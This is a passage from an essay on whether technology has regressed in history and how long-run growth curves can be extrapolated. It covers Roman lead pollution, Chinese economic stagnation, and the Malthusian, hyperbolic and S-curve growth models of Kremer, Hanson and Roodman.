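The same ice covers the rise and decline of Rome in much more detail. McConnell and colleagues melted 423 metres of ice core, which gave them about twelve readings for each year of the Roman period. They dated the ice to within a year or two by counting annual layers, and subtracted the natural lead from dust and volcanoes. They then used a model of the winds to estimate how much lead European smelters had emitted. The finer record puts Roman lead production higher under the emperors than under the Republic. Some historians had concluded the opposite from earlier research, which had only 18 samples for the whole period from 1100 BC to AD 800.

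Emissions in the peaceful first two centuries of the empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in 165. About a century later, during the wars and epidemics of the third century, they reached their lowest level since 900 BC. The first major recovery came only around 750, nearly six centuries after the plague arrived. Delile and colleagues report that other detailed records put the return to early Roman levels at about 1200, more than a thousand years after the plague.

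These figures are only loosely connected to technology, because they measure how much new lead and silver people smelted. Roman mints wanted the silver for coins, but in the third century they cut the silver content of the denarius to under 4%, and the empire then switched mostly to gold and copper-alloy money. Smelting can decline because demand falls, even if smelters keep their skills. The location of the mines also distorts the record, since lead from mines just east of the Rhine reached Greenland up to five times as readily as lead from southern Spain. When the Romans abandoned those German mines in AD 9, after losing three legions, lead in the ice must have fallen by more than Roman output did.

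The peat index gives a similar picture over a longer period.

| Period | Index of mining pollution |
|---|---|
| Early Roman (50 BC–AD 250) | 122 |
| Late Roman (250–500) | 63 |
| Early Middle Ages (500–1000) | 42 |
| High Middle Ages (1000–1300) | 91 |
| Late Middle Ages (1300–1500) | 130 |
| Since 1950 | 28 |

The index counts how many ore samples in a database match the lead isotopes in the peat, so its fall of about two thirds, from 122 to 42, does not mean that mining fell by two thirds. In the last row, the index dropped even though lead pollution reached its maximum in the mid-twentieth century, because that lead came from leaded petrol, coal and imported ores and no longer matched European deposits.

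Lead pollution fell at different times in different parts of Europe. Longman and colleagues date a marked drop to around the year 125 in northern Europe and around 450 in western Europe. Pollution rose again around 1000 in the north and centre, but not until about 1400 in the west. In East Asia, it stayed at levels comparable to Roman Europe's until about 500, then fell and remained low until after 1100. Both ends of Eurasia therefore emitted little lead for several centuries, but this isn't good evidence of a worldwide technological regression. The Chinese developed printing and gunpowder in those centuries, so low lead there evidently did not mean little invention, and the East Asian records are also few.

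Scholars disagree about whether Europeans forgot how to smelt. Longman and colleagues attribute the medieval upturn partly to a rediscovery of mining and smelting techniques in central Europe. Delile and colleagues find that lead isotopes in early medieval peat still match ores from many of the districts that were active under Rome, though such matches show only which ores could have supplied the lead. Archaeologists also know of a large early medieval silver mine at Melle, in France, so it is more likely that miners produced less and lost skills in some districts than that the craft vanished from western Europe.

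### Shipwrecks, pots and roofs

Historians of the Roman economy also count shipwrecks. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue of ancient wrecks in the Mediterranean and the Roman provinces lists more than a thousand, and their number peaks around the first centuries BC and AD. If ships sank at a constant rate per voyage, the later fall in wrecks would mean that trade shrank.

A fall in the number of known shipwrecks is doubtful evidence of a fall in shipping, because divers find some wrecks more easily than others. Most known wrecks are visible because of a heap of clay jars, or amphorae. From the second century, merchants carried more of their wine in wooden barrels, which rot. As an invented example, suppose that 100 ships sink in a century, 80 of them carrying amphorae, and that divers find 30% of the amphora wrecks and 5% of the rest. They will know of 25 wrecks. If 100 ships sink in a later century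 but only 40 carry amphorae, divers will know of 15, a fall of 40% with no change in shipping. Divers have also searched the coasts of France and Italy far more thoroughly than those of North Africa.

Pottery is better evidence because it survives almost everywhere and ordinary people used it. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that in Roman Italy even peasants ate from well-made pots and farmers put tiled roofs on barns. After the empire fell, such goods became rare or disappeared. Britain lost the most. Its potters gave up the wheel for two centuries or more, builders stopped working in mortared stone and brick, and people stopped using small change. Ward-Perkins judges that the British economy was simpler in the fifth century than it had been when the Romans invaded. Cattle, which had grown larger under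 Rome, shrank again in several provinces.

Other historians stress continuity. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) treats the period from about 200 to 700 as a time of religious and cultural creativity. People in the successor kingdoms kept using Latin, Roman law and church organisation. Chris Wickham, in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005), accepts that exchange became simpler but connects this to weaker states and poorer landlords, who collected less from the peasants. Some studies of skeletons find that people in post-Roman Europe grew taller. Watermills also spread, and monks at Nendrum in Ireland, which Rome never ruled, built a tide mill in 619.

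In much of this dispute, the two sides are discussing different things. Brown's evidence on religion and ideas cannot refute Ward-Perkins's evidence on roof tiles, and a peasant may eat better under a weak landlord while using worse pots. Ward-Perkins has the stronger case about what people could make in Britain and much of the western empire, but his case is only about the West. In Constantinople, builders completed the great dome of Hagia Sophia in 537 and built another after an earthquake brought it down. In the West, potters in parts of Gaul still used the wheel when potters in Britain did not.

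### Song to Qing China

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese used gunpowder in weapons, navigated with the magnetic compass, invented movable type and smelted iron with coke. In the 1090s the official Su Song built a water-driven astronomical clock tower. Invention later slowed, and by the nineteenth century China was far poorer than north-western Europe.

Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, reconstruct Chinese output from tax registers, local gazetteers and other records. They estimate farm output mainly from cultivated land and grain yields, with separate series for industry and services. Total output in 1840 was 7.9 times its level in 980. Output per head was about the same in 1620 as in 980, but by 1840 it had fallen to about 70% of that level. These figures imply that the population grew about elevenfold between 980 and 1840, with some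 of that growth in territory that later dynasties added.

The size of the fall is uncertain. For the Northern Song, Broadberry and colleagues calculate that a typical error in the farmland estimate would shift total output by about 14%, and one in grain yields by about 7%. If both errors inflated the figure for 980, the true fall by 1840 would be about 12% instead of 30%. The series also has gaps from 1120 to 1400 and from 1620 to 1690, when dynasties fell and record-keeping failed. It therefore misses a sharp drop in output and population between the Northern Song and the Ming, which makes the plateau look smoother than it was.

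*Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates that China's total factor productivity grew under the Northern Song and mostly shrank under the Ming (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1911). This doesn't prove that the Chinese forgot techniques, since worse organisation could produce the same decline. So could measurement errors, because for China the paper has to assume that capital kept pace with output, and it uses the number of book titles to stand for education.

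China's plateau was not unusual. Broadberry and Zhai report that incomes in Italy and Spain also showed no lasting growth between 1300 and 1800. Britain and the Netherlands grew no faster than other countries in good periods, and pulled ahead mainly because their economies shrank less often and less severely. The Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, kept up with them until about 1700. A society may therefore need protection against downturns as much as it needs inventors.

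### Why better techniques raised population more than income

Malthus's argument that population absorbs the gains from better farming explains how output could grow eightfold while people became no richer. A simple version of the model takes land as T, population as N and the level of technique as A:

output = A × √(T × N)

income per head = A × √(T / N)

People have more surviving children when income is above some level y*, and fewer when it is below. Income therefore returns to y* in the long run, and population settles at N = T × (A / y*)². If farmers double A, income doubles at first, but then population slowly quadruples and income falls back to y*.

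Under the model, China's flat or falling incomes could have gone with large improvements in technique (A) or hardly any. Population grew elevenfold while income fell to 70% of its old level. If farmland stayed the same, A rose to 2.35 times its old level. If farmland grew fourfold (an invented figure), A rose by only 18%.

Epidemics and wars test the model, which predicts that survivors will become richer. They did in Italy, Britain and the Netherlands after the Black Death of 1348, and in the Yangzi Delta when the population collapsed between the Ming and Qing dynasties. The gain disappeared in Italy as the population recovered, but it lasted in Britain and the Netherlands. The simple model cannot explain a lasting gain unless something else changed too, such as better techniques or later marriage.

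Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) tested the idea across countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. Places with better land and an earlier start in farming had denser populations in 1500, but not clearly higher incomes. The weak point is the income data from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Broadberry and Zhai describe many of his early figures as guesswork, set at or near bare subsistence. Such data would show flat incomes whether or not Malthus was right.

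### Why Chinese invention slowed

Malthus's theory can explain flat incomes, but not fewer inventions. In *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973), Mark Elvin proposed a "high-level equilibrium trap" to explain why invention slowed in China. In his account, Chinese farming and water transport had become so good by pre-industrial standards that known methods could improve them little further. Population grew until it used up most of the surplus. Labour became cheap and materials expensive, so merchants had no reason to buy labour-saving machines, and few people could afford more than the basics. Elvin cited a hemp-spinning machine that was described in a treatise of 1313 and later fell out of use.

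The trap explains why labour-saving machines were unprofitable, but cheap labour should have encouraged inventions that saved land, fuel or metal. Rich families in the Yangzi Delta also had money to invest. Broadberry and colleagues' figures fit Elvin's account of high income under the Song and Ming. But they show income falling well below that level under the Qing, which fits better with Philip Huang's argument that families divided their land into ever smaller plots.

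Other historians put more weight on political unity. An emperor who ruled the whole country could end a line of work everywhere with one decision, and the examinations for government posts rewarded mastery of the Confucian classics over practical knowledge. Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe, by contrast, had many rival states but one community of scholars, who wrote to each other across borders. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another state and keep his readers, and a ruler who drove out skilled people strengthened his neighbours.

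The timing within China gives this theory some support. The Song shared the Chinese world with the strong Liao, Xia and Jin states, and the slower centuries came mostly under unified empires. But India was also divided for long periods without a similar burst of invention, so competition between states cannot be enough to produce one. Mokyr's version fits India better because it also requires a shared market for ideas, though that is much harder to measure than the number of states.

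### Tainter's falling returns on complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a general theory of sudden falls in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and public works. These require labour and food, and people adopt the most rewarding solutions first, so each addition tends to bring less benefit than the one before. Eventually the society uses a lot of labour and food for little benefit and has no reserve for emergencies. Breaking up into smaller and simpler units can then be a rational way to reduce that burden.

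Suppose a society of complexity C uses C units of resources a year to maintain itself and gets benefits of 10√C units (an invented formula). At C = 25, benefits are 50 and the surplus is 25, the highest possible. At C = 81, benefits have risen to 90 but the surplus is only 9. The simpler society could bear a drought that took away 15 units, but the same drought would ruin the more complex one, whose people would be better off returning to C = 25.

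Rome is Tainter's main example. Early conquests paid for themselves, and after the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC they stopped taxing citizens in Italy. Later conquests brought in less and required permanent garrisons. Emperors debased the coinage, then enlarged the army and raised taxes, until some peasants abandoned their land.

Nobody has found a way to measure a society's complexity or the return on it, so critics complain that one can always diagnose falling returns after a collapse. Tainter's theory also doesn't easily explain why the eastern half of the empire, which had the same institutions, lasted until 1453. Peter Heather argues in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that the countryside prospered in much of the fourth-century empire, and that pressure from the Huns and Goths brought down the West. Falling returns may explain why a society had little in reserve,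 but the shock still needs explaining. In the Greenland ice record, the major drop in Roman smelting coincides with a plague and doesn't follow a steady decline.

### Cardwell's Law

The historian Donald Cardwell observed in *Turning Points in Western Technology* (1972) that no nation had stayed highly creative for long. Mokyr named this Cardwell's Law and suggested that it holds because the winners from one wave of invention become vested interests that resist the next. A new technique destroys the value of old skills and equipment. Its benefits spread thinly over many buyers, while the losses fall on a few producers, who have good reason to organise against it through guild rules, licences and bans. In the seventeenth century, for example, many German towns banned a loom that wove several ribbons at once.

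Resistance to new technology succeeds only if the government supports it. When English textile workers smashed machines between 1811 and 1813, Parliament sent troops against them. Mokyr argues that competition between states makes governments less willing to protect old trades, because a country that bans a useful machine may soon face neighbours who use it. Guilds obstructed new techniques but also trained apprentices, and historians still dispute which effect was larger.

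A change of leader is weak evidence that creativity wears out. If ten societies were equally inventive and luck decided which one led each century, the leader of one century would have only a 1% chance of also leading the next two. Leadership would keep changing even if no society declined. To support Mokyr's mechanism, we would need evidence that resistance grew and blocked particular techniques.

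Even if Cardwell's Law holds for individual societies, technology as a whole may keep advancing. Broadberry and Zhai find that Dutch productivity grew strongly from the 1540s to the 1620s, and British productivity from the 1640s. Britain later lost its lead to Germany and the United States, but world technology kept advancing. The law could stop progress everywhere only if all inventive societies blocked new techniques at the same time, or if one government ruled them all.

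### Guns in Japan and the Ming fleet

Two famous stories suggest that governments have deliberately halted whole technologies. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin told how the Japanese adopted firearms from the Portuguese in 1543, soon used them on a huge scale, and then went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868.

The Tokugawa shogunate restricted gun-making and made owners register their weapons, but it never abolished guns. David Howell shows in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that villagers kept many of them to hunt and to scare animals off their crops, and that domains kept arsenals and schools of gunnery. Japan had little fighting after 1638, so demand for better weapons fell. Its gunsmiths went on making matchlocks while Europeans moved to flintlocks and later designs. When foreign warships became a threat, the Japanese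 caught up quickly. In 1850, craftsmen in the Saga domain used a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets as far as East Africa. The fleets were an expensive diplomatic display, and the Ming court had more urgent uses for the money once the Mongols threatened the northern border. The repaired Grand Canal also let the court ship grain without going to sea. The state gave up its largest ships, and some of the skill of building them probably died out, though historians doubt that the ships were as long as the official Ming history claims. Popular accounts add that the court burned the ships, banned ocean travel and withdrew from the world. The evidence for the burning is weaker, and the first bans on private sea trade date from 1371, before the voyages. Smugglers ignored the bans until the court relaxed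 them in 1567, and Chinese merchants sailed to south-east Asia in large numbers.

In both cases the government limited how people used a technique, and improvement slowed because the technique had lost its main customer. Neither government erased the underlying knowledge. Each decision was safe for as long as no nearby rival could exploit it, which changed for Japan when well-armed outsiders arrived in the nineteenth century.

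### How long states last

Researchers have tried to quantify collapse by measuring how long states survive. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. In such a distribution, the risk of ending is the same every year, here about 0.45%. An empire would have about a 63% chance of lasting another century whether it was ten or three hundred years old.

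Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied more than 300 pre-modern states in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* and reached a different result. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Arbesman's sample may have been too small to reveal such a rise. The answer also depends on what counts as the end of a state, since a database can count a palace coup, a change of dynasty or a foreign conquest as one.

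Neither result is much evidence about technology. When the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, Chinese farmers and printers kept their skills, and income per head rose for a time because so many people had died. The Qing state that followed lasted more than 260 years, and people became poorer for most of that time. Roman smelting reached its low point two centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. The Tasmanians, who had no state, also lost bone tools. The end of a state is a good sign of technical loss only where the technique depended on that state, as Linear B depended on the palaces.

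### Losses that stayed regional

After every known collapse, people elsewhere still had advanced techniques. Greeks got an alphabet from the Phoenicians, and scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad preserved Greek science that western Europeans had largely stopped reading. Su Song's clock stopped working after invaders carried it off in 1127, and the Chinese later adopted mechanical clocks from Jesuit missionaries.

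People in the Indus valley and the Maya region regained the ability to write, but not the knowledge that had depended on their old scripts. The Indus cities declined after about 1900 BC and their script disappeared. People in the region wrote again more than a thousand years later in other scripts, and nobody has deciphered the old one. Spanish priests burned Maya books in the sixteenth century, and although scholars can now read most Maya writing, they cannot recover what those books contained.

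Bostrom accepts that some regions stagnated or went backwards for long periods, but thinks the overall direction of technology is unmistakable in hindsight. The cases support him, though they are limited evidence. They also show how much recovery depended on people outside the affected region who had kept the old technique or found a better one.

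## Extrapolating long-run growth

Regional collapses hardly show in figures for the whole world. World population and output have risen enormously over the past 12,000 years, fastest in recent centuries. Several researchers have fitted curves to this record and extended them into the future. Their forecasts include steady growth, growth that levels off, and infinite output within a few decades, and much of the difference comes from the choice of curve.

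On an exponential curve, the growth rate stays the same. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. On an S-curve, the quantity grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The table applies each curve to a hypothetical economy whose output is 1 today and growing by 3% a year. The S-curve assumes that output is now at 10% of its ceiling, and the hyperbolic curve assumes that the growth rate rises by roughly 5.5% for every 10% rise in output.

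| Curve | 100 years ago | 20 years ago | Today | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1 | 21 | Infinite from year 62 |

Twenty years of data would barely distinguish these economies. A century of data would identify the hyperbolic curve, which is one reason researchers want the longest series they can get. But even a century would hardly separate the exponential curve from the S-curve, although their forecasts differ by a factor of more than two.

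### How weak the early figures are

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying population by income per person. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC. He assumes an income of $400 per person per year in 1990 dollars, Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This puts world output at $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019.

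Maddison's world estimates before 1820 cover only the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although survivors of the Black Death in Europe probably became richer. The economist Brad De Long built a different series by extending a nineteenth-century relationship between income and population growth back to the Stone Age. His series shows income per person rising between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's shows it falling.

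The population figures come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical but said they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky". In a database that climate modellers use, the uncertainty is about 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

Errors of this size can change the shape of the curve. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rose from 0.038% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true number in the year 1 was 255 million, well inside the 75% band, growth instead fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. Growth is certainly far faster today than in antiquity, but we cannot tell from the early figures whether it accelerated smoothly or stayed low until a late jump.

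### Kremer's link between population and invention

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Michael Kremer gave a serious reason for such a curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and used population estimates going back a million years.

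Kremer combined Malthus's theory with the idea that more people have more ideas. One person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it, so an invention can benefit everybody however many people there are. He therefore assumed that technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g × N

Here A is the level of technique, N is population and g is a constant. In the simple Malthusian model of the last section, with a fixed amount of land, long-run population is proportional to the square of A, so population grows twice as fast as technique in percentage terms:

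growth rate of N = 2g × N

Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250. However many doublings follow, they all fit within 2,000 years of the start.

In this simple form, the growth rate is proportional to population, so the exponent is 1. Roodman reports that two of Kremer's estimates of the exponent were 1.03 and 1.22.

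Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the regions that began with more people should have had more advanced technology by 1500. They should also have been more densely populated, because technology limited population. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, which is the order Kremer expected. The order is less clear among the least populated regions, since Henrich's figure of 4,000 Tasmanians implies a higher density than Kremer's figure for Australia. These comparisons support the theory only modestly, because the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

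Kremer's mechanism requires people to have more surviving children as they become richer, but in the twentieth century they began to have fewer. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Von Foerster's formula gives about 7 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. In October 2026, a few weeks before his doomsday, the population is a little over 8 billion. Kremer knew about the fall in fertility and allowed for it in his full model, so the formula's failure is stronger evidence against extending the simple curve than against his account of earlier centuries.

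### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits the same history with a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. His preferred version has three, each much faster than the last. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the old one.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant | Growth in output while dominant |
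|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (forecast) | More than 590-fold (minimum) |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also compares the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly. If the next growth mode speeds up growth by one of these three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson says his results "weakly" suggest that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

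Hanson's curve misses his 54 data points by 1.7% on average, while his best hyperbolic curve misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. But his model ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. One of his early population figures is also doubtful. Roodman found that its source, a 1984 paper, states a population of half a million, but the population density and inhabited area in the same paper multiply to 9.65 million.

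Growth since Hanson wrote his model has not accelerated as his preferred fit implied. That fit makes the change from farming to industry very gradual, with 2020 as the halfway point, when the growth rate should have been the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

This failure does not rule out another growth mode. The economy has changed mode only twice, or three times if brain growth counts, which is too few to estimate when the next mode will come or how fast it will be. Hanson's simpler model, which adds four exponential curves together, gives possible doubling times of 0.05 to 4 years for the next mode. His forecasts from the same history differ by a factor of about 150.

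### Roodman's random hyperbolic model

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have pushed growth off any smooth path. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, included such shocks in his model. In simplified form:

growth rate of output = s × output^B + δ + random shocks

B, the scale effect, measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. When B is 0, growth is exponential, and when B is above 0, the growth rate tends to rise. A negative δ represents losses such as forgotten techniques and can make a small economy shrink to almost nothing, so the model can produce collapse as well as explosive growth.

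Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gives a B of 0.55. Without shocks or losses, each doubling of output would take about 68% as long as the one before. The last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, so the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's own median date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. His date is earlier because growth in his fitted model is faster than the world's recent growth.

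The feedback in the model comes from standard growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double the first three, output doubles, because they have in effect built a second copy of the economy. If they double technology as well, output quadruples. With four times as much output to invest, they can add four units to each input in the next generation, taking each from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's growth model avoids this feedback by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

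According to the fitted equation, the chance that the economy of 2019 never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. No historical evidence could justify that much confidence. The figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, and most of the uncertainty is about that assumption. When the model is fitted to the longer data series and started a million years ago, it gives a 98% chance that output never explodes. So in the model, collapse is a серious risk for early humans but a negligible one for people now.

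Roodman gets a modern collapse only by adding natural resources to a more detailed model without random shocks. Production uses up the resources, which renew themselves slowly. Output shoots upward, resources run down, and output then falls almost to zero. The simulated people never change their behaviour as resources become scarce, so the result shows only that accelerating growth can end in collapse as well as in infinity. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the long-run path is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

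### What the hyperbolic fits miss

Roodman tested how much the poor early data matter. He lowered and then raised all his output figures by amounts that matched their uncertainty, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. Other choices gave median dates between 2041 and 2060. But when he lowered or raised the figures, he moved them all in the same direction. An error in the figure for a single date, such as the year 1 in the earlier example, could change the pattern of acceleration more.

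Critics in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argue that the early figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that some researchers made them partly from theories of population growth. Fitting a growth theory to such figures may just recover those researchers' assumptions. In a comment there, Roodman evidently agrees that the data may be too bad for advanced mathematics to add much to a verbal argument. He also points out that any curve "fits" the past if nobody says how large the errors around it should be, which is a good reason to prefer a model like his that makes failures visible.

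His model fails in two periods. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories, and growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also unusually fast. Since 1960, growth has fallen further and further below what the model predicts. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than a fluctuation around a smooth trend, and the past sixty years look like a second break.

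The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years. Other hyperbolic forecasts are close to his. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives about 2040, and Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) gives 2052, plus or minus ten years. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they extend the same kind of curve from much the same history.

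*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration of growth and its later steadiness. For most of history, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened once richer people began to have fewer children. If Davidson is right, the old curve alone is not a reason to expect explosive growth, which would require a new way to turn output into much more research.

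### Growth by constant additions

All the curves so far describe growth in percentages, but productivity may instead grow by about the same amount each year. The economist Thomas Philippon argued for this in *Additive Growth* (2022), using total factor productivity in the United States since the Second World War and longer series for 23 countries. He found that constant additions fit the data better than constant percentage growth and gave better long-range forecasts.

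Suppose productivity doubles in 70 years, which is about the length of the post-war record. If it grows by the same amount each year, it will reach 4 times its starting level after 210 years. If it grows by the same percentage each year, it will reach 8 times. Yet the two paths are never more than about 6% apart during the first 70 years, and errors in measuring capital or prices could hide much of that gap.

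Economists usually prefer the exponential view because output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years, as Davidson notes. In the United States it has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. This steady growth doesn't refute Philippon, because output per person also depends on education, hours of work and capital. In the standard model, with a capital share of one third, output per worker eventually rises with productivity to the power of 1.5, so if productivity rises fourfold through constant additions, output per worker rises eightfold.

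Philippon also found breaks after which the yearly additions were larger, including one in the United States around 1930. If such breaks kept coming, a series of straight lines could look much like an exponential curve over the centuries. If they stopped, the percentage growth rate would gradually fall towards zero. His evidence gives good reason to doubt that growth at a constant percentage is the natural default, but it is little help in predicting when the next break will come.

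### Why a ceiling is hard to see

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, which biologists use for populations with limited food. For a quantity y with a ceiling K:

growth rate of y = r × (1 − y/K)

When y is tiny, it grows at almost the full rate r. Its growth rate has fallen by only 10% when y reaches 10% of the ceiling, and by half when y reaches half the ceiling.

Suppose that r is 3% a year. The quantity takes 80 years to rise from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, while its growth rate falls only from 2.97% to 2.7%. If ordinary booms and recessions move annual growth by about 2 percentage points either way, even a 20-year average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, which is larger than the 0.27-point slowdown caused by the ceiling. A forecaster could therefore miss the ceiling throughout those 80 years. In only another 73 years, the quantity would reach half its ceiling and its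 growth rate would fall to 1.5%.

People who believe they have found a ceiling face the same difficulty. A few slow years can be noise, or the end of one technology before another takes over. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, based his "law of accelerating returns" on the second possibility. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but claims that when one nears its limit, people switch to another with a higher limit. In computing, engineers moved from electromechanical switches to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that successive S-curves like these add up to exponential or even faster growth.

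Whether successive technologies sustain long-run growth depends on the timing and size of the steps. If each new technology has ten times the ceiling of the last and arrives every 30 years, capability grows by about 8% a year on average. If the gap widens to 60 years, growth drops to about 4%. If the gaps keep widening, or each new ceiling is a smaller improvement than the last, the sequence levels off too. Forecasters can't tell from one technology's S-curve when its successor will arrive.

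The physicist Theodore Modis objects that the sequence should itself follow an S-curve, because all growth in nature eventually does. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) summarises his case. Modis points to world population and American oil production, which looked exponential before they began to level off. He expects major breakthroughs to become less frequent, and he puts the ceiling for computers at about 10^25 operations per second, whereas Kurzweil expects 10^50 or more.

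These forecasts will be hard to tell apart for a long time. If the exponential trend continued, computers would reach about 6 × 10^23 operations per second in 2045, which is 6% of Modis's ceiling. Growth along a logistic curve with that ceiling would have slowed by about 6% by then, too little to notice. Modis is right that no physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever, but his general rule doesn't identify the ceiling. Kurzweil has good evidence that computing moved from one technology to another several times, but much weaker evidence that every other field will do the same.

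### The price of reaching orbit

Spaceflight looked like a technology that had reached its limit. In a talk on futures without superhuman intelligence, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge put the price of launching cargo to low Earth orbit at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. He said it had been stuck there since about 1980, and he wanted any major programme of human spaceflight to aim first at cutting it by at least a factor of ten.

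Three years later, the American company SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 rocket for the first time, and in 2017 it began reusing the first stage. Harry Jones of NASA compared prices in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018). SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch of up to 22,800 kg for $62 million, or about $2,700 per kilogram. The Space Shuttle had cost about $54,500 per kilogram, far above Vinge's range.

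The $2,700 figure is somewhat too low because it combines the advertised price of a launch that recovers the first stage with the maximum load, which a Falcon 9 can carry only if SpaceX gives up that stage. With the smaller load, the price was nearer $4,000 per kilogram. Vinge's range comes to about $6,000 to $12,000 in 2018 dollars, so the price had fallen by a third to two thirds. SpaceX then raised its list price to about $70 million by 2024. The plateau ended, but Falcon 9 customers have not yet received Vinge's tenfold price cut.

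Someone who fitted an S-curve to launch prices in 2007 would have had almost thirty years of evidence for a limit, but the physics would have cast doubt on it. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs around a dollar at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launch prices were thousands of times higher, and most of the money went on building complicated machines and throwing them away. Rockets can't get close to the minimum energy cost, but the gap left a lot of room for improvement.

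Government buyers also had little reason to demand cheaper rockets. Vinge suggested that they promise a fixed amount of business to anyone who could meet a target price. NASA had already begun paying companies in 2006 to develop cargo services, and its contracts helped finance the Falcon 9. Kurzweil's account fits this case in that a new approach followed one that had stalled. But the wait was about thirty years, and the new approach depended on customers and policy as well as engineering.

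### Why 2% growth cannot last

Physical limits also apply to the world economy, though they are much further away. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considers what would happen if output kept growing by 2% a year. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is now. He puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at less than 10^70, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

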